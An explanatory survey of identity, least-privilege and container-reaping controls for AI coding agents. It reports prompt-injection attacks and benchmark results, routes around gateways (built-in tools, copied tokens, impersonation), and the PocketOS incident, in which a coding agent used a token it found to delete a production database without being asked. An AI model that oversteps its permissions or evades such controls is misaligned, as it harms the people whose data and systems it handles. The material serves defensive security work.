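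Every agent on the platform also receives its own certificate when it starts. The gateway checks this certificate and passes it to the services behind it as the caller's identity. The network rules deny any connection not explicitly permitted. The platform binds each running instance to one user and one task, and deletes the instance's network identity when its pod stops. The design therefore separates agents from one another as well as from their secrets.

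There is little evidence that Agyn's design works. The paper's evaluation is a table comparing seven features across five platforms, and Agyn is the only one listed with all seven. For the other four, a dash can mean partial support or unknown status. The developers report no attempts to attack the system and no measurements of its speed. Their claim that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials is based on where the secrets are stored, and it holds only if the agent can't break into the neighbouring container or get a tool server to reveal its settings.

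Docker's sandbox runs the agent in a small virtual machine and stores the keys in a proxy on the host. All traffic leaves through the proxy, which checks each destination against a list and adds the right key to permitted requests, so the agent never receives the key. The proxy also logs which requests it allowed and refused, giving the engineer a record that the agent can't edit.

A program that holds secrets for others in this way is often called a credential broker. It prevents an attacker from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but a compromised agent can still use the key by sending requests through the broker. In Docker's example, the engineer has to create a read-only key at AWS first, because the sandbox has no information about what a key permits. If she stored a key with full access, the proxy would add it to any request to a listed address.

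The broker can also become a confused deputy. If the coding agent and the support agent use the same tool server, and that server holds a password for the whole database, both agents can get everything in it unless the server checks which agent is calling and what that agent may see. According to South, the Model Context Protocol has not fully standardised how a tool server authenticates to the service behind it, and developers often write their own solutions. A tool server might therefore accept a delegated token from the agent but log in to the code host with one fixed key, so the code host receives neither the engineer's name nor the agent's.

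### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

Token exchange becomes harder when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the coding agent asks a testing agent to run a check for the engineer. The testing agent can exchange the token it received for a new one that lists the testing agent as the current actor, with the coding agent nested inside as a prior actor. Jones and colleagues allow any depth of nesting, but prior actors are included only as a record, and a service must ignore them when it decides whether to grant access.

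This leaves the authorisation server responsible for limiting permissions. If the engineer and the testing agent may publish releases but the coding agent may not, a server that checks only the first two could issue a publishing token, letting the coding agent publish through the testing agent. The server can prevent this by never granting more than the incoming token allows, but the shop has to adopt that rule itself. South lists chains without a clear way to narrow permissions at each step as an open risk.

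Some standards writers want to close such gaps by extending current standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines OAuth with WIMSE, the Internet Engineering Task Force's work on workload identity across several systems. The July draft, hosted by the IETF (2026), applies existing standards "rather than defining new protocols" and aims to identify what they lack. South gives the best reasons for this approach. An agent that calls a service is a client application, and developers have years of experience securing those. If each vendor invented its own identity system for agents, developers would have to integrate each one separately, and each would have its own weaknesses.

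*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses a token made of a chain of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the task on. Each agent that hands over work adds a signed block that names the recipient, states the purpose and narrows the permissions. A service verifies the whole chain and rejects it if any block allows more than the one before. The last agent can add a block that records the result and its cost.

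The main advantage is that an agent can narrow a token without contacting the server that issued it. The coding agent could start a helper for 30 seconds and let it read only one folder, even if the helper belonged to another company that shares no authorisation server with the shop. With OAuth, only a server can issue the narrower token. Prakash also cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, which found that none of about 2,000 tool servers authenticated their callers. The scan shows how little protection developers had set up, but not that OAuth would have failed them. The Model Context Protocol now offers OAuth as an option.

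Prakash's tests suggest that AIP adds little overhead. Checking a simple token takes 0.049 milliseconds in one implementation and 0.189 in another, and each handover adds 340 to 380 bytes. In a trial with several agents and a real model, AIP accounted for 0.086 percent of the total time. It rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, across six categories, but he chose the attacks himself. An agent that follows injected instructions while holding a valid token would pass every check, as it would under OAuth.

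He also overstates OAuth's weakness when he writes that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, since nested actors can provide one. People extending OAuth describe the weakness more accurately. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) observes that the standard permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain. It proposes six sets of such rules, called profiles. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that OAuth's token types have no consistent way to represent the actor.

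None of these proposals is a finished standard. Kasselman and colleagues submitted the first version of their draft as individuals on 2 March 2026. Prakash, whose paper appeared the same month, noted that the draft's authorisation section still read "TODO Security". Kasselman and colleagues last revised the draft in July. The IETF's WIMSE group has since adopted it and continues the work under a new name, but adoption does not mean that the group has approved the contents. The drafts by Prasad and colleagues and by McGuinness are individual proposals. Unless renewed, the first expires on 17 December 2026 and the second on 29 October 2026. AIP is one researcher's proposal, with working code in Python and Rust.

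The shop has little reason to wait for any of them. Its agents can all reach one authorisation server, which can narrow the permissions at every handover and record the chain, whereas AIP would require every service to accept a new kind of token. The argument for AIP is stronger where agents from different companies pass work to one another, because no single server has authority over all of them. But a token that services can verify without contacting its issuer is harder to revoke early, so these chains would depend heavily on short expiry times.

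Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that identity protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so. This objection applies to both OAuth and AIP. If a supplier's agent deleted the shop's orders at the end of a valid chain, the signatures would show how the task reached that agent, but the two companies would still have to settle who pays. Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose registering agents as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or company.

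## Least privilege when the task is not known in advance

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule allows a program only the privileges it needs for its job, but nobody can list those in advance for the shop's coding agent. When an engineer asks why refunds come out wrong, the agent decides during the run whether to read the currency code, query the orders or search the payment logs, and the shop has to grant permissions before the agent makes those choices. If the shop grants every permission the agent might need, most go unused in any one run, but an attacker can use them all. If it grants only what a typical run needs, the agent fails on unusual tasks.

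"The job" is ambiguous too. It could mean everything the coding agent will ever do, this one refund question, or the next tool call. A smaller job needs fewer privileges, but a person or system has to decide on them more often. Most agents have privileges broad enough for any job. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), they run by default as a single account with full access to every tool and all data.

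Models that have more access than they need don't reliably avoid using it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time when a weaker one would have sufficed. Attackers make this much worse. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests with five injected attacks each. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55 percent of the time against agents that choose one step at a time and 79.05 percent of the time against agents that write a plan first.

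Training can reduce ordinary mistakes. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to use only the authority each task needed, and excess-authority errors fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. They offer this training as a complement to permission checks. It can't replace the checks, because the shop still has to assume that an attacker controls the model.

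### Five ways to limit a permission

A permission can be narrow in one respect and wide in another, and no single mechanism limits all of them.

| What the shop limits | Example | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The orders table, not the address table | Role-based access control |
| Action | Read, not delete | Role-based access control |
| Argument | Any number of copies except zero | Policy engine at the tool gateway, or an admission rule in Kubernetes |
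| Time | Fifteen minutes, or a single call | Token expiry and call limits |
| Network destination | The gateway and the model provider, nothing else | Egress rules |

Under role-based access control, an administrator lists actions and resources in a role and assigns the role to an identity. Kubernetes roles can only add permissions, so an agent's safety depends on what the administrator leaves out. *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs*, a guide from the training company KodeKloud, lists several permissions that grant more access than they appear to. For example, an agent allowed to run commands inside existing pods for debugging can also use each pod's identity.

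A tool's design also limits what an agent can do. KodeKloud compares a tool that passes any text to Kubernetes' command-line program with one that restarts a single named deployment after checking its namespace. The first lets the model do whatever the tool's credential allows, while the second only lets it restart deployments. However, the second tool's credential may still permit deletion, so the tool offers protection only while an attacker has to go through it.

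Checking a tool call's arguments requires a control that reads the content of each call. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway sends the agent's name, the user, the tool and the arguments to a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules written as code. His sample rules allow reads within the agent's own namespaces and change requests to approved repositories. They require human approval for disruptive actions in production.

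Egress rules control where the agent's container can connect. His agents start with no outbound access, and he then allows connections to the cluster's name service, the gateway and the model provider's hostname. The provider's rule has to use the hostname because the IP addresses behind it change. Egress rules add a second limit to every other permission, because an agent can't use even a valid credential if it can't connect to the service that accepts it.

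### Why a role cannot forbid scaling to zero

Suppose the shop runs a second agent that adds copies of the checkout program when traffic rises and removes them at night. In Kubernetes, an object called a deployment records how many copies should run, and the agent's role lets it change that number. Changing it to zero stops the checkout. The administrator can't write a role that allows ten but forbids zero, because both changes are the same action on the same resource and roles can't refer to the number.

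An admission rule can reject a request based on the number of copies specified. When the agent's request arrives, the API server authenticates the caller and then checks the role, which allows the change. Before storing the new number, the server evaluates any admission rules against the content of the request. Podala Narasimha gives a rule for accounts in the agents' namespace with the condition `object.spec.replicas > 0`, so the server rejects a request for zero copies. He also sets the rule to reject requests if the server can't evaluate it.

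The gateway could reject the same call earlier, with more information about the user and the session, but it checks only the calls that pass through it. An attacker who copies the agent's token out of the container may be able to call the API server directly. The token still identifies the agent's account, so the API server applies the same rule and refuses the call. Podala Narasimha deliberately puts the restriction at both the gateway and the API server.

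This protection applies only to the identities the rule matches. His sample matches only the agents' accounts, but in his full design the agents have no route to the API server, and tool servers make the calls under their own accounts. The architecture calls for rules that match those accounts too, so anyone who copies only the sample would leave them uncovered. Kubernetes also lets an authorised account impersonate a user. If the agent impersonates an engineer, the API server evaluates the request under the engineer's name, and a rule that matches only agents won't apply. The rule also won't apply to a thief who uses the engineer's own token.

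The sample also accepts requests that omit the number. Before relying on the rule, a team should therefore send real requests for zero copies, both by editing the deployment and through its separate scaling endpoint. KodeKloud recommends automating these tests, so that the build fails if a change to an agent's role allows a forbidden action.

Podala Narasimha reports no measurements for any of this, and no tests in which people tried to break the design. His paper shows that Kubernetes has the mechanisms and explains how they fit together. He leaves it to later experiments to test whether operators can keep so many policies consistent.

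### From fixed roles to no standing privilege

A fixed role is the simplest arrangement. The administrator reviews it once, and the agent has the same permissions on every run. Because the role has to cover every task, the coding agent can read orders even when it is fixing a spelling mistake or idle. This is standing privilege, and anyone who takes over the agent at any time gets all of its permissions.

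The shop can instead grant permissions for each task. Amazon's cloud supports this with session policies. A program requests temporary credentials for the agent's role and attaches a narrower policy, and the credentials allow only what both the role and the attached policy permit. KodeKloud's example lets an agent investigating an incident read one store of log files for 15 minutes. As with delegated tokens, something outside the agent has to choose the narrower policy.

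In the third arrangement, the agent's identity has no standing permissions. Each permission is granted only when a task or call needs it, which is often called just-in-time permission. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, called for an end to standing privilege in guidance that KodeKloud dates to March 2026.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues permissions for individual calls. The model proposes a call and declares an intent from a fixed list. A policy engine checks, among other things, that the intent suits the tool, that the agent has completed any required earlier step, and that the new permission wouldn't form a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds. If the checks pass, the engine signs a token for that action, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. In the paper's banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and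 works once.

They also check where sensitive arguments come from. A payment's recipient has to appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the recipient's name appears only in a document the agent read, the engine blocks the payment. The agent can therefore use the payment tool to pay the electricity company the user named, but not an account an attacker wrote into an invoice.

Just-in-time permission moves the standing power to make payments from the agent to a program behind the policy engine. This protects the shop if someone takes over the agent between tasks, but during a task the attacker can still request whatever the policy allows, as with any short-lived token.

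### Who writes the policy for a task

If people write the policy, they have to anticipate the tasks. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's descriptions of the user tasks, and finalized them before running the tests. A bank whose customers always ask for the same dozen things could also write its policies in advance. The shop's engineers will ask their coding agent for things nobody has listed, so the shop may want a model to derive the permissions from each request.

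In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model to predict which permissions a task needs from its description. The data were 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description was labelled with the fewest of 15 permissions that would suffice. Noyan trained the model on 500 descriptions and tested it on the other 100, measuring exposure with the most dangerous permissions counted three times as heavily as the least dangerous. Compared with granting all 15 permissions for every task, a fixed role for each department removed 27.9 percent of the weighted exposure. Adding the model raised the reduction to 84.4 percent.

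However, the combined system withheld at least one needed permission in 23 percent of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10 percent of tasks and rarely grant excess permissions, but no configuration met that standard. The 84.4 percent figure also includes needed permissions that were removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent.

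Some of the errors came from how the permissions were defined. A single permission to read databases accounted for 34 percent of the weighted excess, because it covered both harmless and confidential data, and no model could grant access to one without the other. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions would now help more than improving the model, and the numbers support that.

The more serious worry is that an attacker could influence the model that writes the policy. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) includes an example prompt for such a model, with instructions to assess how risky the query is and, if it looks benign, to permit access to trusted domains that the query mentions. Anyone who can shape the query can therefore try to shape the policy. Noyan concedes that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description".

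It therefore matters what the model reads before it sets the agent's permissions. If it sees only the engineer's question and sets them before the agent opens the malicious bug report, the stranger who wrote the report cannot influence them. But if the shop sends new bug reports straight to the agent as tasks, the stranger writes the description that the model uses to set them. In either case, a fixed role should define the agent's maximum permissions, so that the model can only narrow them.

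A policy-writing model can also be too strict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared their system, AgentCap, with Progent, an earlier system in which the agent's own model writes the policy at run time. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.04 percent of tasks under Progent and 78.35 percent under AgentCap. Progent's policies often limited arguments to values the model had predicted, and so blocked legitimate calls. The comparison favours AgentCap, though, because its developers had read the task descriptions before writing their rules, while Progent had to produce a policy for each task as it came. It therefore provides little evidence about which approach would do better on tasks that nobody foresaw.

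### Experiments that enforce permissions on tool calls

For *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway that runs on a separate machine, where the agent can neither read nor change the policy. The gateway verifies the signature on each user's message to identify the user. It then checks whether that user's role may use the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable and whether calls are too frequent.

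The first experiment tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, each run five times. Among the models that completed every scenario, the best refused all eight attacks and the worst refused 38 percent of them. The most expensive model refused half. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded with any model. This result follows almost directly from the design, as Kodathala acknowledges, because each scenario needed a tool that the policy reserved for the agent's owner, and the caller was never the owner.

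The second, more informative experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and hides an attacker's instructions in the material they read. Kodathala tested two models on 20 combinations of banking task and attack, with the gateway allowing payments only to payees on a list. Neither model completed an attack even without the gateway. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100 to 80 percent.

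Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran a much larger test, with 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from a second benchmark, InjecAgent.

| Study | Benchmark and model | Attack success without and with enforcement | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala | AgentDojo banking, Fable 5 | 0% and 0% | −20 points |
| Kodathala | AgentDojo banking, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% and 0% | −20 points |
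| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% and 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% and 0% | −7.2 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% and 8.63% | −11.7 points |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% and 0% | −5.9 points |

Each AgentCap figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Some of the remaining attacks against GPT-4o only required the agent to write a certain text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used arguments that the policy's writers hadn't protected or fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted, so the checks worked as written but didn't cover these attacks.

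Such checks add too little delay to justify avoiding them. AgentCap takes a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 microseconds to verify one. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to answer. A gateway on another machine also adds a trip across the network, but that is still short compared with the time the model takes to answer.

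Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in tools for files, web pages and the command line switched on. The model did the sensitive work with the built-in tools, and the gateway never received a request. AgentCap's guarantees also hold only if nobody can bypass its interface. An operator has to remove the routes around these controls, for instance by setting egress rules and keeping credentials off the agent's machine.

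### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. Its founder, Crane, published a first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own.

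The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tries out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, and searched for a token to do this. It found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups stored with it. Nobody had attacked the agent, and its standing instructions prohibited destructive git commands that the user hadn't requested.

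The two companies disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane writes that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that this token covered the whole account and that narrower types existed, though he admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* confirms that the types differ in which resources they reach. An account token reaches everything its owner can reach, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one environment. But Crane seems to be right that access is too broad in one respect, because none of the three types separates permission to add a domain from permission to delete a volume.

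A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion, because the volume was in production. But if the domains belonged to production, the narrowest token that could manage them could apparently also have deleted the production database. PocketOS could have restricted the token to certain resources, but not to certain actions. A token that expired soon after the domain work would have helped, whatever its scope.

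KodeKloud's claim that short-lived credentials for each task make such an incident "structurally impossible" is true only if the agent can't find any other credentials. Even if PocketOS had given its agent a perfect 15-minute credential, the forgotten token would still have been in the file. A rule that applied only to the agent's own identity would also have failed, because the request arrived under the account's name. To prevent the incident, PocketOS would have had to run the agent in a container without that file or without a route to Railway's API.

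When Crane wrote, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now had the same delay. The delay applies no matter who sends the request or which token they use, so it would have limited the damage even though the request passed every identity and permission check.

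### What the restrictions cost

Strict permissions can make an agent fail at its work. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in hardened environments. On 82 tasks known to be solvable under the strictest policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 82.5 to 79.3 percent, a drop roughly the size of the margin of error. Its cost rose by about 24 percent, from $41.65 to $51.67. The 82 tasks exclude any that the policy may have made impossible, and a company would lose the most on those.

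The loss also depends on how well the restrictions suit the work. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its system, SEAgent, completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while another system, IsolateGPT, lost up to 34 percent. In one of Noyan's tests, a rule withdrew web access from any agent that also had permission to read uploaded files. Because every agent in the company already had that permission, the rule blocked 31.1 percent of the data department's legitimate tasks, even though none of them needed to read an uploaded file. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use both permissions should avoid most of these failures, but Noyan didn't test one.

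Blocking some calls does no harm. *LEANGUARD* (2026) counts the calls that its checks blocked on two sets of agent tests. The largest group was 572 authorisation failures, 338 of which were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed.

When a policy is too strict, the usual remedy is to let a person approve exceptions. If the shop's engineers have to approve 50 harmless requests a day, they will probably start approving them without reading. Podala Narasimha acknowledges this danger and proposes counting and timing approvals, but he has no data yet. His design is meant to keep the number of approvals low. Agents don't need advance approval to read or to propose changes. They do need it to change production directly, and they can't delete anything in production. Each approval covers one exact call and expires, so an attacker can't reuse it for another.

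The shop can also ask for one approval per piece of work. Terraform, a tool that creates cloud infrastructure from written descriptions, separates planning a change from making it. In KodeKloud's arrangement, the agent has read-only credentials and writes a plan, an engineer reviews it, and a separate identity carries out exactly the saved plan. The engineer reads one document instead of a stream of requests. Railway's delay requires even less work, because people have to act only if a deletion was a mistake.

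### Harmful actions that every rule allows

The attack using the malicious bug report described earlier stays within all five limits. The coding agent may read orders and open change requests, it does both within the permitted time, and it connects only to approved services. Checking where arguments come from doesn't help much, because the change request goes to the correct repository. The shop could also require the text of the change request to come from a trusted source, but this would block many legitimate edits, because the agent bases most of them on files it has read.

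AgentCap's ban on dangerous combinations is a partial answer. The shop could forbid the agent from having permission both to read orders and to open change requests in the same session. One session would reproduce the refund fault and another would write the fix. Somebody would still have to pass the findings from the first session to the second, and those findings could contain the stolen orders.

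Benchmarks can miss harm of this kind. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the system reduced the measured attack success rate to zero for two models, from 46.5 percent and 44.1 percent. Yet injected instructions still diverted some payments to payees the user already knew, which the benchmark didn't count as successful attacks. In nine of the workspace tests, one model carried out deletions the attacker had ordered. In a travel test, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy didn't forbid it.

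The approved-payee list in Kodathala's experiment has the same weakness. It blocks a payment to a stranger, but it would allow an injected instruction to pay the landlord twice.

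## Ending idle containers automatically

Suppose the shop's coding agent finishes the refund fix at noon and nobody shuts down its pod. Its permissions are still narrow, but no task needs them any more, and anyone who gets into the pod at midnight can still read the orders. In reaping, an outside process called a reaper automatically terminates containers that are no longer needed.

Several other mechanisms look similar but end different things.

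| Mechanism | What triggers it | What it ends | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token expiry | The token reaches its end date | One credential | The container, which receives a new token |
| Scaling to zero | Demand stops | The running pod | Its definition and stored files, ready for a restart |
| Fixed maximum lifetime | The container reaches a set age | The container, even in the middle of a task | Stored files and outside effects |
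| Clearing of dead processes | A process has already exited | Its entry in the operating system's process table | The container and everything running in it |
| Reaping | No live task needs the container | The container | Stored files and outside effects |

Programmers also use "reaping" to mean clearing dead processes. Unlike a dead process, an idle container can still run code and use its credentials.

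### The security case

Cost is the main reason the documentation for these tools gives for ending idle containers. When it introduced Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on its platform, Kubernetes (2026) expected agents to sit idle for hours between tasks and offered scaling to zero to save resources. The Agent Sandbox guide to shutdown times also mentions runaway tasks and untrusted code.

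While the coding agent waits, its model processes no input, so nobody can inject instructions into it. But a malicious library from the morning's tests may have left a process running in the container. That process can read the repository and the test data, pick up each new token, and connect to every service the egress rules allow. Any text a stranger planted in the agent's context will also remain there for the next task. Ending the container removes both the process and the context. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate, short-lived sandbox for each session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination between sessions.

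Nobody cited here has measured how much harm reaping prevents, and the documentation for the reapers described below contains no security measurements. The benefit must depend on how fast the attacker works. Reaping helps against attackers who arrive late or want continued access, but someone who copies the orders in the first minute loses nothing when the container ends half an hour later.

### One sweep, step by step

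Three open-source projects show how a reaper for agents works. IronClaw is a personal AI assistant, Clawbox runs sub-agents in Docker containers, and TanStack publishes libraries for web applications, including one that runs agents in sandboxes. JupyterHub, which gives users their own servers for interactive programming, has a similar tool for idle servers.

The reaper queries Docker or Kubernetes for every container with a certain label, which the agent platform attaches when it creates the container. The reaper can't rely on the platform's own list, because the platform may have lost it in a crash. IronClaw's developers wrote their reaper because a crash between creation and cleanup would leave containers "orphaned indefinitely". The query misses any container that lacks the label, so the shop should stop agents from creating unlabeled containers.

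**A periodic scan can compare running containers with live tasks.** IronClaw scans every five minutes and skips containers less than ten minutes old. It looks up each remaining container's job and keeps the container if the job is active. Clawbox scans every minute and treats any container missing from its list of tracked containers as an orphan. It sets no minimum age, so it has to record each new container before a scan finds it.

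IronClaw treats a container as orphaned if it can't find the container's job in its register, so a mistake in the register can end live work. In TanStack's *Reaping & Retention*, a sweep that can't tell whether an agent has finished reports "unknown" and leaves the sandbox alone until the time limit passes. This is less likely to destroy work, but IronClaw's rule cuts off access sooner. That seems better for an agent with access to customers' orders, provided the register survives a restart.

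Neither IronClaw nor Clawbox measures idleness. A reaper can do so by comparing the time since a container's last activity with a threshold, as JupyterHub's idle culler does with a default of ten minutes. It can also use a lease, a claim on the container that lapses unless renewed. In the shop, the program that assigns tasks could renew the coding agent's lease every few minutes while a task is live. If that program crashed, the renewals would stop and the reaper could end the container.

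A sweep that ends idle containers should first save what the task needs. In TanStack's design, an agent keeps working after its user disconnects, but the server that would have saved the transcript stops following the run. The sweep therefore replays a finished run to save its transcript before destroying the sandbox. Without a sweep, the application loses that transcript unless the user comes back. The sweep skips any run that another server has claimed, since the user may have just returned.

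To terminate a container, IronClaw first calls its own function for stopping a job, which also revokes the job's token. If that fails, it asks Docker to stop the container, allowing ten seconds, and then removes it by force. This fallback doesn't revoke the token and, according to the code's comments, is expected to run after a restart. Whether the token still works after the restart depends on where IronClaw keeps its record of valid tokens. On Kubernetes, a reaper also has to delete or suspend the object that manages the pod. If it deletes only the pod, Agent Sandbox's controller will start a replacement.

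Clawbox ignores the results of its stop and remove commands and counts the container as reaped either way. Its log may therefore be wrong, but if the container is still there a minute later, the next scan will try again. TanStack reports a failed destruction, but no later sweep retries it, because the run has already received a final status and left the list. Somebody has to read the log and destroy that sandbox by hand. A safer reaper would confirm each termination by listing the containers again, retry any that remain, and alert an engineer if the retries failed.

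### Time limits that nothing enforces

TanStack's example sets a 30-minute limit for runs whose users have disconnected. To enforce it, the application must call a library function on a schedule, and each call performs one sweep. An older version of TanStack's page describes the limit as "enforced by nothing" without a sweep. The library gives no warning if a developer forgets to schedule the calls.

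A schedule can also stop after it has started. In TanStack's example for Cloudflare, a cloud platform, an alarm has to set the next alarm each time it runs. If a sweep fails before setting the next alarm, reaping stops permanently. The shop should therefore monitor the sweeps as well as the containers, and alert an engineer if no sweep has succeeded for two intervals.

Agent Sandbox enforces deadlines with its own control software. A sandbox with a `shutdownTime` ends at that time, but one without it runs until somebody deletes it, according to the Agent Sandbox reference. A separate setting deletes a sandbox some time after its work has finished. Kubernetes' default restart policy can stop this setting from working, because Kubernetes restarts the container whenever it exits and the work never counts as finished. The project calls the results "zombie sandboxes" and recommends turning off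 restarts for one-off tasks and setting a shutdown time for long-running agents.

None of the lifecycle settings in that reference measures idleness, so the shop has to decide how to tell when a sandbox is idle. The program that assigns tasks could treat the shutdown time as a lease, setting it 30 minutes ahead and postponing it while the task is live. If that program crashed, Agent Sandbox would still end the sandbox at the last time set. The agent must not be able to change the shutdown time.

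### How long access can last

If the reaper sweeps every five minutes and ends containers that have been idle for at least 30, a container that stays idle will end after 30 to 35 minutes, depending on when the next sweep comes. An attacker who works only inside the container loses access when it ends.

An attacker who has copied a token out of the container can keep using it elsewhere. Let *T* be the idle threshold, *S* the time between sweeps and *L* the token's lifetime. If the kubelet renewed the token just before termination, and the service that receives it doesn't check whether the pod still exists, access can last for

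*T + S + L* = 30 + 5 + 60 = 95 minutes

after the agent's last useful work. The usual figure is lower. Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019) expects the kubelet to request a new 60-minute token for each pod about every 48 minutes. At termination the newest token therefore has between 12 and 60 minutes left, and access ends between 42 and 95 minutes after the last useful work.

| Arrangement | Idle threshold | Sweep interval | Token lifetime | Longest access |
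|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 min | 5 min | 60 min | 95 min |
| More frequent sweeps | 30 min | 1 min | 60 min | 91 min |
| Shorter idle threshold | 10 min | 5 min | 60 min | 75 min |
| Shortest token Kubernetes allows | 30 min | 5 min | 10 min | 45 min |

The shop gains most by shortening the token's lifetime, which also can't interrupt a slow task as long as the agent's program rereads the token file. Once the interval between sweeps is short, sweeping more often barely helps.

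Access can end sooner if the service checks whether the token's pod still exists. Kubernetes' API server rejects a token once the token's pod is gone. If the pod gets stuck during deletion, the server starts rejecting the token 60 seconds after the deletion time recorded on the pod. Other services can make the same check by sending the token to the API server's TokenReview interface. A service that only verifies the signature with the cluster's public keys will accept the token until it expires. For the shop's order database, TokenReview would cut the longest access from 95 minutes to just over 35, but it would require an extra request to the API server.

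Kubernetes has no separate command to revoke a pod's token, so an operator who distrusts a token has to delete the pod. When the reaper deletes a pod to end an idle container, it also revokes the pod's token. Removing the whole machine revokes the tokens more slowly. Kubernetes' *Bound service account token improvements* explains that the server checks a pod's token only against the pod, and that Kubernetes deletes a removed machine's pods after a delay.

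Cloud credentials can last much longer. The token exchange described earlier relies on the cluster's public keys, so it can still succeed after the pod is gone. The resulting credential has its own lifetime. AWS role credentials last one hour by default but can last up to 12. If a thief exchanges the copied token in its last minute, access could last 155 minutes with the default and more than 13 and a half hours with the maximum.

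Ending the pod doesn't affect a cloud credential already issued, but the shop can block it at the provider. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, a change to a role's policy also applies to credentials issued before the change. AWS can also deny everything to sessions that began before a chosen time, but this denial applies to every user of the role, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. If three runs of the coding agent share a role, cleaning up after one this way would cut off the other two until they obtained new credentials. An administrator can also deny a single session, which suits a reaper better, but the shop has to record which session belongs to which run.

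If someone has copied a fixed API key from the container, reaping doesn't limit its use at all.

### Why the measurement must come from outside

JupyterHub determines when a server was last active from the proxy that carries its traffic and from the server's own reports. Anyone who controls the server can presumably keep it alive by sending such reports indefinitely. Only one of the two proxies discussed in JupyterHub's documentation supplies traffic data, so with the other the culler relies on the server's reports alone. That may be acceptable for a student's notebook, but not for an agent that the shop assumes an attacker controls.

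TanStack's sweep also reads evidence from inside the sandbox. It looks for an exit line at the end of the agent's journal, a file that a compromised agent could probably edit. But the agent would gain little by leaving out the line, because the time limit starts when the user disconnects, which the application records outside the sandbox. Writing a false exit line would only end the sandbox sooner.

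The shop could instead measure activity at the gateway that carries the agent's tool calls. An attacker can't alter the gateway's log, but can make one harmless call every ten minutes to make the container look active. The register of live tasks is better evidence, because once the engineer has closed the refund task, the agent's container is no longer needed, however many calls it makes. The register also has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent could keep its own task open.

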